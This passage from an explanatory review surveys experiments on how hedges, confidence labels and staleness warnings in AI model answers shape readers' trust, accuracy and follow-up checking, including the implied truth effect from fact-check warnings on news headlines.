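- The first-person group (92) saw half of the answers begin with words such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- The impersonal group (94) saw half begin with words such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".
- The remaining 114 people had no AI answers.

Each participant saw hedges on a random half of the answers, so the hedges did not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

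| Measure | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Final answer right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Right when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Reported doing their own internet search | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |
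| Willingness to use the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced readers' agreement with the AI and their confidence in its answers, and significantly raised the readers' own accuracy. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, none of them statistically significant.

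When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still got 52% of the questions wrong, compared with 35% for people without AI. The group without AI also had the best overall accuracy, but only because the AI was wrong half the time. If the AI had been right on 80% of questions and people had responded the same way, accuracy would have been about 77% with unhedged answers, 82% with first-person hedges and 75% without AI.

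The three groups that saw AI answers did not differ significantly in how often they used other sources. But within the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for significantly more of the hedged answers (34%) than the unhedged ones (23%). These self-reports call for some caution, because participants said they had used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right. A reader who does this would accept an outdated answer if an old page's title matched it.

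### Why "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" had different effects

Kim and colleagues point to research on persuasion, which finds that first-person language engages people more. In their study, 21% of participants who saw first-person hedges attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the AI system, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often thought that the sources conflicted or that the question was hard (52%, compared with 41% of the first-person group).

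When the AI was wrong and its answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal and control groups. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people warier of the others too. This fits the idea that first-person wording points to a limitation of the system, which is a reason to doubt all of its answers, rather than to the difficulty of one question.

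So the first-person hedge worked partly like a generic disclaimer, while the impersonal one worked more like a warning about a specific answer. On the answers that carried a hedge, the impersonal wording lowered agreement by 14 percentage points compared with unhedged answers in the same group, and the first-person wording lowered it by 6.

This explanation is tentative because the breakdown by right and wrong answers was exploratory and each person saw only eight answers. Agreement, confidence and accuracy also did not differ significantly between the two wordings when compared directly. The only significant difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system.

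### The same hedges on a hundred answers

How useful these responses are depends on which answers are hedged. An impersonal hedge made people about 15 points more likely to reject a wrong answer, but also 12 points more likely to reject a right one. Suppose readers respond the same way to the hypothetical assistant with 20 outdated answers and 80 current ones.

If the hedge appears only on the 22 flagged answers, 14 of them outdated, readers accept about two fewer outdated answers and reject about one more current one, for one fewer mistake overall. If it appears on all 100 answers, they accept three fewer outdated answers but reject about nine more current ones, for six more mistakes overall. First-person hedges have smaller effects on the answers that carry them, so hedging only the flagged answers would again prevent about one mistake, while hedging all 100 would add about one.

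These benefits are modest for a flag that catches 70% of outdated answers. Readers in the experiment still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers, and a more accurate flag would not change that.

### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

Hedges should help readers more when they are based on a signal that helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of such a signal reaches readers. They showed people a question and a model's explanation of its answer, but not the model's own confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

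For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took that confidence from the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other three. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true". They then compared the model's confidence and the readers' estimates by two measures, expected calibration error and AUROC. Each comparison gives a gap:

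calibration gap = calibration error of readers' estimates − calibration error of the model's confidence;

discrimination gap = AUROC of the model's confidence − AUROC of readers' estimates.

The *calibration gap* is how much further readers' estimates are from the true rates than the model's own estimates are, and the *discrimination gap* is how much worse readers are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

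In the two main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and GPT-4o mini answered 336 short questions from TriviaQA. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, which made the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini was right on 63% of its set, compared with 85% of the 5,000 questions the set was drawn from.

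"Ordinary" in the table means that readers saw the model's default explanation. "Matched" means that the explanation's wording followed the model's confidence.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers, ordinary | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers, matched | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
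| AUROC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers, ordinary | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers, matched | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Each model's own confidence separated them better, by 0.14 to 0.19 (the discrimination gap). Readers' confidence also matched actual accuracy less closely than the model's did. This calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers were overconfident in the answers. It was 0.02 for GPT-4o mini, which was itself somewhat underconfident.

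Readers who thought they knew a subject were not clearly better at this. Among people who judged GPT-3.5's exam answers, those who rated their own expertise above 50% had an AUROC of 0.60 and the others 0.58, with no good evidence of a real difference.

### Longer explanations raise confidence

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the model begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and then give a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while an answer with only the statement of confidence had about nine.

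Each step down in stated confidence clearly lowered readers' confidence, whichever model had written the answer. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with none). Both figures are low because the wording in this comparison did not depend on the model's confidence.

An explanation can therefore offset a hedge. If an assistant warns that someone may no longer hold an office and then writes three paragraphs about that person's career, the extra text may restore some of the confidence that the warning removed. Nobody has tested the effect of combining an explanation with a warning about dates.

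### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Participants in the study saw every level of wording about equally often on each question, whatever the model's confidence, although UC Irvine (2025) described the wording as linked to confidence when it announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The researchers created that link afterwards by keeping only the ratings where wording and confidence matched. For GPT-3.5, they kept "I am not sure" when confidence was 0.65 or lower, "I am somewhat sure" when it was above 0.65 and up to 0.75, and "I am sure" when it was higher.

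Measured this way, matched wording narrowed the discrimination gap by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. It narrowed the calibration gap by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. For GPT-4o mini, readers' estimates became better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the best-performing thresholds and reported results on the same ratings they had used to choose them. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, which would close a little under 40% of each gap. That average includes some thresholds nobody would choose, so a realistic figure may lie between it and the reported one. Filtering also can't show how people would respond after seeing many matched answers and learning to depend on the wording.

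The low-confidence explanations sometimes gave reasons for doubt as well as a hedge, because the prompt told the model to write why it was not sure. One explanation for answer A ended by naming D as correct. In another experiment, with 81 people, the researchers had the models rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less certain. The results were similar, with AUROCs of 0.68 for GPT-3.5 and 0.69 for PaLM 2, so the reasons for doubt that the original prompts asked for can't explain the whole effect.

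Matched wording did not improve readers' own answers to the exam questions. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people could search, and there were only two possible answers, so rejecting one left the other.

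### If the signal misses outdated facts

Wording that matched the model's confidence helped readers because that confidence predicted which answers were right. Confidence signals are useful but far from perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold over half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

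A good overall score can also hide complete failure on outdated answers, because AUROC averages over every kind of wrong answer. Suppose that 80% of a model's wrong answers are inventions and 20% are outdated. If its confidence separates right answers from inventions with an AUROC of 0.81 but can't separate them from outdated answers at all, the overall figure is

0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.50 ≈ 0.75.

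This figure measures GPT-3.5's confidence in the exam experiment. The matched wording could therefore look just as successful in a test without helping readers with outdated facts. Exam and trivia questions, like those in PopQA, would rarely reveal this problem.

Like faithful hedging, this wording would mislead readers about some facts. Under the thresholds for GPT-3.5, a model that is 90% confident in the outdated answer "Tom Wolf" would open with "I am sure", the opening that gave readers the most confidence.

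*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of hedges that miss errors. In one condition, hedges appeared on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. People accepted 34% of those turns, compared with 59% of the same turns in the comparison condition. Their acceptance of correct turns barely changed (74%, compared with 79%).

In another condition, hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, and 69% of the hedged turns were wrong. Acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of correct turns that were hedged fell further, from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of errors without a hedge rose from 56% to 62%. None of the differences between this condition and the comparison condition was significant, so the rise could easily be chance, though it is what one would expect if people took a missing hedge as reassurance.

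The medical experiment gives little support to the idea that hedging some answers makes people trust the unhedged ones more. People who saw impersonal hedges accepted 67% of unhedged wrong answers, the same as people who never saw a hedge, and people who saw first-person hedges accepted fewer. But the hedges were placed at random on half the answers, so people had little reason to treat a missing hedge as a sign that an answer was right. Users might learn to do so with an assistant whose flags are usually right.

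### Moderate and strong hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues also measured how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening | Relied on |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

All of these figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that about 25 people judged each opening. If so, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could come from only four people. The difference between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is much too large to come from so few.

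Reliance on answers that open with "I'm not sure" is also far lower than in the medical experiment, where people agreed with 73% of answers that had a first-person hedge. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trivia game, adapted from the earlier study, in which players see the opening words of an answer but not the answer itself. They gain points for relying on a right answer, lose points for relying on a wrong one and score nothing if they choose to look it up later. In the medical experiment, people saw a full answer with links and had to choose yes or no. Percentages from one task are therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to the same phrase in another.

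How strong a hedge should be depends on how often a flagged answer is wrong. If gains and losses in such a game are equal, a player should rely on any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. In the original hundred-answer example, 36% of flagged answers were current, which justifies a strong hedge. On the slower-moving facts, 56% of flagged answers were current, so the same hedge would lead people to check answers they would do slightly better to accept.

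How much people rely on a hedged answer also depends on how confident the system's other answers sound. In *REL-A.I*, 50 people played with two systems that used the same 20 moderately confident openings, such as "I believe it's". One system also used ten very confident openings, and the other also used ten uncertain ones. People relied on the moderate openings significantly less when the more confident system used them.

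Strong warnings that some answers may be out of date could therefore make milder wording on others more convincing. After several answers that begin "I'm not sure this is still correct", a user may take "I believe it's Wolf" as fairly firm. The same phrase would sound doubtful from an assistant that rarely hedged. The researchers also cite findings that a system's early overconfidence distorts how much people rely on it later, even after its stated confidence becomes accurate. Adding good warnings to an existing assistant may therefore not help its regular users right away.

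### From uncertainty to outdatedness

The experiments give good reason to expect that people will notice a warning within an answer that it may be out of date, and that they will become less confident in the answer. They also suggest that the warning's benefit will depend on whether it appears on answers that are actually out of date. Both conclusions could hold even if readers interpret a warning about dates somewhat differently from "I'm not sure".

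The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over, because a warning such as "This may have changed since 2024" gives readers a reason for doubt that they can compare with what they know. Someone who remembers an election in 2025 may reject the answer immediately, while someone who thinks little has happened since 2024 may dismiss the warning.

The effects of first-person and impersonal wording may not carry over either. "My information ends in May 2026" describes a limit of the assistant, while "This office may have changed hands" describes a possible change in the world. If readers respond as they did to the medical answers, the first warning will make them warier of everything the assistant tells them, and the second mainly of that one answer. But a cutoff date also implies that older facts are reliable, which "I'm not sure" does not.

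The accuracy gain from the medical experiment is the least safe figure to apply to warnings about outdated answers. A reader who rejects a wrong "yes" knows the answer is "no", but rejecting an outdated name doesn't tell the reader the current one.

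## What people take confidence labels to mean

An assistant's interface can show confidence separately from the text of an answer, as a label or a percentage. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people understand a numerical confidence label in several incompatible ways, even though a number seems harder to misread than "probably". They combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment, all with people in the United States who already used AI chatbots. Their labels expressed general confidence, and none concerned outdated information.

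### Four meanings of one percentage

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 for an hour each. They showed them pictures of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects. Each reply came with a confidence indicator, such as "high" or "low", or 85% or 30%. The participants' explanations of what confidence meant included:

- the chance that the answer is right;
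- the share of the answer that is right;
- how closely the answer matches the source it cites, or how much of it comes from that source;
- proof that the system has already checked the answer.

One participant said that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. Several people switched between meanings of the label during the same interview.

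These differences matter when part of an answer is outdated. Suppose an assistant writes ten sentences about Tom Wolf and labels them "90% confident". Nine are right, but one states that he is still governor of Pennsylvania. A reader who thinks the figure is the share of the answer that is right would find it accurate. If the figure measured agreement with a source, it could be 100%, because a page from 2022 would support every sentence. A reader who thinks the assistant has already checked the answer has no reason to look for the error. As Warren and colleagues point out, someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check less than someone who reads it as an 85% chance of being right.

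Participants often wanted an explanation of where the number came from. Some evidence from a different kind of label suggests that defining a label changes its effect. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that the label "AI-generated" made people believe both true and false news headlines less. People assumed that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. When the researchers explained that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft, the label no longer made people sceptical.

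A staleness flag such as "This office may have changed hands since 2024" needs less explanation, because it gives the reason for doubt. A missing flag is much more ambiguous, since a reader could take it to mean that the fact rarely changes, that the assistant is sure of it, or that the assistant looked it up today.

### How people say they check answers

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Almost all (94.7%) said they checked some answers but not all, while 14 people said they always checked and 39 said they never did. They most commonly checked by looking for more information online, reading the sources the chatbot provided and seeing what other people had said about the topic online.

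Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common methods, along with comparing several chatbots. But 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 59% considered this important for everyday matters such as recipes and travel plans. A label that appears automatically could therefore reach many people who would not ask for one.

The survey probably overstates how much people check. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants reported using linked sources about twice as often as they clicked a link.

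Respondents were also split on whether they checked only answers that seemed obviously false, with an average of 3.12 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who check only those answers will miss most outdated ones, which rarely look false. The survey listed seven specific reasons for checking an answer, including high stakes and possible bias, but not outdated information, so it can't show how often people check for that reason.

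### One labelled answer per person

The experiment, in June 2025, had 5,151 participants. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. Warren and colleagues randomly varied three things:

- **Topic.** The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure.
- **Correctness.** The answer was right or wrong. For example, the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.
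- **Indicator.** The answer came with a small confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, icons for its sources, source icons with matching language such as "Plant experts agree", or nothing.

The four versions that expressed confidence showed high confidence to some participants and low confidence to others, whether or not the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy, their trust in the chatbot, their overall impression of it, and whether it gave them enough information to judge the answer. The table shows the accuracy ratings for those four versions combined.

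| Comparison | Average accuracy rating, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Right answers / wrong answers | 3.77 / 3.62 |
| High confidence / low confidence | 3.77 / 3.62 |
| Gardening / mathematics / medicine | 3.73 / 3.75 / 3.60 |

The stated confidence and the correctness of the answer each affected ratings by about a sixth of a standard deviation. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, they separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

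A label that was always correct would improve this only a little. The study found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether the answer was right, so the two differences can be added. If every right answer were labeled "high" and every wrong one "low", the gap would be about 0.31 points and the AUROC about 0.59. Steyvers and colleagues reported AUROCs near 0.69 for matched wording, but their participants judged 40 answers each instead of one.

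The ratings also suggest that few people took the labels literally. Answers labelled as low confidence averaged 3.62, which is between "partially accurate" and "mostly accurate". Someone who thought an answer had only a 30% chance of being right would presumably rate it lower. Participants may have ignored the label, given it another meaning or relied on their own judgement. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no question about what the label meant to participants.

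The format made little difference. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with a small confidence label or source icons than with a percentage (by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations). Most interviewees had preferred percentages. Higher trust isn't necessarily better, since many of the answers were wrong.

Warren and colleagues report no significant difference between the plain answer and any other format. This is weaker evidence against labels than it seems, because the comparison combined the high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each format. If "high" raises trust and "low" reduces it, the two effects partly cancel out, so a label could look useless even if people pay attention to it. The comparison between high and low confidence is more informative, and it shows a small effect.

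Warren and colleagues also write that confidence indicators seemed less effective for medical questions. The accuracy ratings don't support this. People rated medical answers lower overall, but the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

### When participants learned whether the answer was right

The researchers then told participants whether the chatbot had been right and asked again about trust and overall impressions. The differences between formats were no longer significant. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.94 standard deviations.

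The labels' effect was bound to shrink once readers knew whether an answer was right, because that is what a label estimates. Readers could still use the label to judge whether the system's warnings are reliable. One interviewee said that a chatbot's mistake would be easier to accept if the chatbot had warned the user by expressing low confidence. The comparison between formats could not detect such an effect because it again combined high and low confidence.

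Warren and colleagues directly compared how much trust changed after high and low confidence labels. It fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence. They suggest that people judge a confident mistake harshly because it breaks an expectation the label created, and that cautious labels may therefore be preferable. But high confidence had also led to more favourable ratings at the start, so trust had further to fall, and both groups could have ended at the same level. Cautious labels also have drawbacks. If an assistant understated its confidence in every answer, its labels would be close to a generic disclaimer, and users might reject more right answers.

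Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could learn whether this chatbot's "high confidence" answers were usually right. People might pay more attention to labels that had proved reliable, or less to labels they had seen many times. The design also can't show what people infer when one answer has a warning and the next doesn't, because participants who saw an answer without a label had no reason to think that the chatbot ever used them.

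### Headlines without a warning

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that putting warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings more believable. In their first study, 5,271 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no warnings, while the other group saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines.

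On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating of false headlines without a warning rose from 0.220 to 0.229, and that of true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. Both effects were small, but the increase in belief was about a third as large as the decrease. The study could detect the increase because it collected over 126,000 ratings.

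In the second study, 1,568 people said whether they would consider sharing headlines on social media. The warning was much more obvious than before, with "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. One group saw it on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those warnings and also saw "TRUE" on 12 of 16 true headlines. The table shows how often people said they would consider sharing each kind of headline.

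| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When the researchers used only "FALSE" stamps, people became more willing to share the four false headlines without a stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed this effect and slightly reversed it.

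### Why a missing warning raises belief

Pennycook and colleagues explain the effect as an inference. A headline without a warning might be one that nobody has checked, or one that fact-checkers have found to be true. The second possibility makes it more credible. They show with a model based on Bayes' rule that a rational reader should believe such headlines more. In a simplified version, where fact-checkers make no mistakes,

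P(true | no warning) = π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − c)],

where π is the share of all headlines that are true and c is the share that fact-checkers have checked. In the second study, half of the headlines were true and the researchers told participants that fact-checkers had checked 75%. A headline without a stamp therefore had a probability of

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8

of being true. That matches the actual set, where 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true. If fact-checkers had checked only 10%, the probability would be 0.53, and a missing warning would mean very little. With "TRUE" stamps as well, a headline without a stamp is simply unchecked, so its probability stays at π.

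Participants' answers about the headlines support this explanation. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38% thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16% of the group that also saw "TRUE" stamps. The 38% weren't especially careless, because 12 of the 20 unstamped headlines had passed a check if the 75% applied equally to true and false headlines, and participants could answer "it could be either" only by writing it in.

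People who trust unmarked headlines more may therefore be reasoning well and will be right more often than not. The harm comes when they also put more trust in false headlines that fact-checkers missed. This harm is greater if they overestimate how much has been checked.

### How strong the evidence is

Not every experiment has found the effect. In the comparison of general warnings with headline tags described earlier, the tags did not measurably change belief in untagged headlines (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2021). That experiment took place in May 2017 and had 2,994 participants.

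The difference in the number of ratings helps reconcile the two results. Clayton and colleagues collected about 23,000 ratings (nine headlines for each of about 2,560 people), less than a fifth as many as Pennycook and colleagues collected in their first study. An increase of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be hard to detect with that many ratings, so the experiment is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

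A small effect could still matter if it applied to many headlines. Suppose that fact-checkers mark a share s of all false headlines. Using the estimates from Pennycook and colleagues' first study, the average change in belief in false headlines is

−0.032 × s + 0.011 × (1 − s),

which is zero when s is about 0.26. If fact-checkers mark less than about a quarter of false headlines, the warnings increase belief in false headlines overall. The sharing rates in the second study put the threshold at about a third, which is the figure Pennycook and colleagues give. They acknowledge that the effect could be smaller where people know that most headlines haven't been checked, and the threshold would then be lower.

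Studies of whether warnings work often don't test what happens when most false posts carry no warning. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants, but a high proportion of the false posts in those experiments carried warnings.

Pennycook and colleagues ran both studies as surveys rather than on a social network, and showed participants political headlines instead of full articles. The second study measured only what people said they would share.

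### If a staleness flag misses an outdated answer

In the hundred-answer example, 72 of the 78 answers without a flag are current. A user who understands this should raise their estimate of the chance that an unflagged answer is current from 80% to 92%. The implied truth effect is justified in this case, and it saves the user from looking up answers that are still right.

Suppose that the flag depends on the model's uncertainty and therefore misses most outdated answers. If it catches only 4 of the 20 outdated answers and still wrongly flags 8 current ones, 16 of the 88 unflagged answers are outdated. That is 18%, only slightly below the 20% for all answers. A user who still believed that only 8% of unflagged answers were outdated would accept too many of them, and would be more likely to believe the outdated answer "Tom Wolf" because it had no flag.

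No published experiment appears to have tested whether warnings about outdated AI answers cause this harm, so it remains an inference from news headlines. The closest evidence is from the experiments on hedges described earlier, which show no clear sign of it.

People may interpret a missing flag differently when it comes from an assistant rather than a social media platform. On social media, the fact-checker is separate from the headline's author, so a missing warning could mean that the fact-checker has approved the headline. An assistant usually writes both the answer and the warning, so a user might take a missing flag only as a sign that the assistant is confident, which could weaken the effect. But the interviewee who thought that high confidence meant a completed check shows that some users still infer that the answer was checked. A user might also see thousands of answers from the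 same assistant and learn to rely on missing flags, which nobody could do during a short survey.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for identifying the uncertain parts of a model's answer, warns that users may assume the unhighlighted parts have been checked. It adds that the risk is greatest when a model repeats the same wrong claim every time, as a model might with the outdated answer "Wolf". In *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies in online texts, one participant raised the same concern about the tool's highlights. Neither paper tested whether users trusted the unmarked text more.

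### Marking the answers that have been checked

The "TRUE" stamps suggest a remedy. An assistant could use two labels, such as "may have changed since 2024" on risky answers and "confirmed by a web search today" on answers it has looked up. Users could then tell that the assistant had recalled an answer with neither label from its training data and hadn't checked it.

Marking some answers as verified may make people trust unlabelled answers less, even when those are right. In the sharing study, "TRUE" stamps reduced willingness to share unstamped false headlines from 36.2% to 26.9%, but they also reduced it for unstamped true ones from 44.5% to 35.2%. An assistant that verified only a few answers could make users doubt many correct ones.

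A "confirmed" label would also be only as reliable as the search behind it. If the assistant found a page from 2022 that named Wolf as governor and labelled the answer "confirmed", the label would be more misleading than a missing flag. To prevent this, the label could give the date of the page instead of the date of the search.

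## What users write after a hedged answer

In most of the experiments on hedges and labels, researchers chose the answers and asked people what they thought of them. Records of ordinary conversations show what users write unprompted. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) compares users' replies to hedged answers with their replies to other answers, using 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The study covers doubt of every kind and does not separate out warnings about outdated information.

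The pairs come from two public collections. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect their conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered conversations that users of several assistants had made public through share links. Biswas and Lin used English conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from April 2023 to October 2025, so their data includes no models from 2026.

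Neither WildChat nor ShareChat is typical of chatbot use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cautions that WildChat is not a representative sample of ChatGPT users and that heavy users are especially common in it. People may share a conversation because the assistant got something wrong, which would make objections more common in ShareChat than in private chats.

### Sorting the answers and the replies

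Biswas and Lin used software to search each answer for phrases from fixed lists. They counted "may be" as uncertainty, "research suggests" as an appeal to authority, and statements about the answer's limits or conditions as disclaimers. The software recognised links by their format. One match anywhere in an answer was enough for it to be counted, even if the phrase concerned a side issue.

A language model, Qwen3-30B, then classified the user's next message. Suppose that an assistant has named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania. The three main categories would apply like this:

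- "Are you sure?" is *checking*, because the user asks for evidence or confirmation without offering another answer.
- "It's Josh Shapiro now" is *challenging*, because the user disputes the answer or corrects it.
- "How long has he been in office?" is *accepting*, because the user carries on without doing either.

A message that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as challenging, even if the correction is wrong. Biswas and Lin excluded replies that did not respond to a checkable claim or recommendation, which left 368,644 pairs.

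Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these pairs (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person reviewed 200 replies from each category without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking ones and 92% of the challenging ones. The review did not measure how many checks and challenges the model missed, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 28.7%.

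The rate also leaves out every answer that got no reply. Potts and Sudhof (2026) found in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that 63% of a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations contained only one user message. If a user doubted an answer and looked it up elsewhere, the conversation would often be one of these.

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) gives more recent figures, from 9,830 longer conversations with Claude during one week in January 2026. Users checked facts in 8.7% of them and questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%. These are shares of whole conversations and use different definitions from the earlier figures, so they don't show that users have become less critical.

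### How much more often users questioned hedged answers

Biswas and Lin report their results as *relative risk ratios*. For checking after an uncertain answer, the ratio is

(checking replies / accepting replies, after uncertain answers) / (checking replies / accepting replies, after other answers).

A ratio of 1 means no difference. The researchers estimated the ratios with a statistical model that adjusts for the topic and type of the opening request, the position in the conversation, the length of the answer and which assistant wrote it.

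For uncertain wording, the ratios were small, at 1.10 for checking and 1.04 for challenging. If 100 users reply to answers without uncertain wording, and 72 accept, 12 check and 16 challenge, these ratios imply 13.2 checks and 16.6 challenges for every 72 acceptances when the wording is uncertain. The share of users who check or challenge the answer would rise from 28% to about 29.3%.

For disclaimers, the ratios were 1.47 and 1.67. In the same example, ratios of that size would raise the share of users who question the answer from 28% to about 38%. So the association isn't small for every kind of warning, and it also depends on what the user asked about.

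| Topic of the opening request | Uncertainty, checking | Uncertainty, challenging | Disclaimer, checking | Disclaimer, challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Seeking information | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.37 | 1.66 |
| Technical help | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Practical guidance | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
| Writing | 1.18 | 1.09 | – | – |

A question about who holds an office would normally count as seeking information. In information-seeking conversations, Biswas and Lin estimate that uncertain wording was associated with 0.7 percentage points more checking and 1.0 points more challenging by users, while disclaimers were associated with increases of 2.4 and 7.3 points. The disclaimer ratios for technical help and practical guidance are too imprecise to distinguish from no difference.

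In technical help, users checked uncertain answers more often (by 1.3 points) but challenged them less often (by 2.9 points), so checks and challenges combined were slightly less common. One possible explanation is that a user who reads "this might be a permissions problem" can see that it is a guess, and so asks a question instead of replying "that's wrong". The increase in checking narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

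Across all topics, uncertainty was the only feature significantly more closely associated with checking than with the other kind of questioning. But this difference is not clear in either collection alone. In ShareChat, both ratios were 1.07. In WildChat, they were 1.18 and 0.96, but the estimate for checking was very imprecise.

### Predicting the next reply

Biswas and Lin also tested how well the model predicted the next reply in conversations they had not used to fit it. They calculated an AUROC for each of the three kinds of reply against the other two and averaged the results, so guessing would again score 0.5.

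| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Features of the answer, such as hedges and links | 0.551 |
| Topic, type of request and position in the conversation | 0.592 |
| Both of these | 0.603 |
| Both, plus the assistant, the answer's length and whether any text was cut off | 0.621 |

The user's request predicted what they wrote next better than the wording of the assistant's answer did, but neither predicted it well. Adding the answer's features to a model that already included the topic, type of request and position improved the score by only 0.011.

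Part of the reason is that a rare feature can't improve predictions much, even if its association with the reply is strong. Suppose that disclaimers appear in 1.0% of answers that users accept and 1.6% of answers that they challenge. The AUROC for telling the two apart by disclaimers alone would be

0.5 + (0.016 − 0.010) / 2 = 0.503.

Refusals appear in 2,159 of the 368,644 answers. Disclaimers are probably about as rare, because the estimates for them are only slightly more precise than those for refusals. The low AUROC therefore doesn't mean that disclaimers make no difference when they appear.
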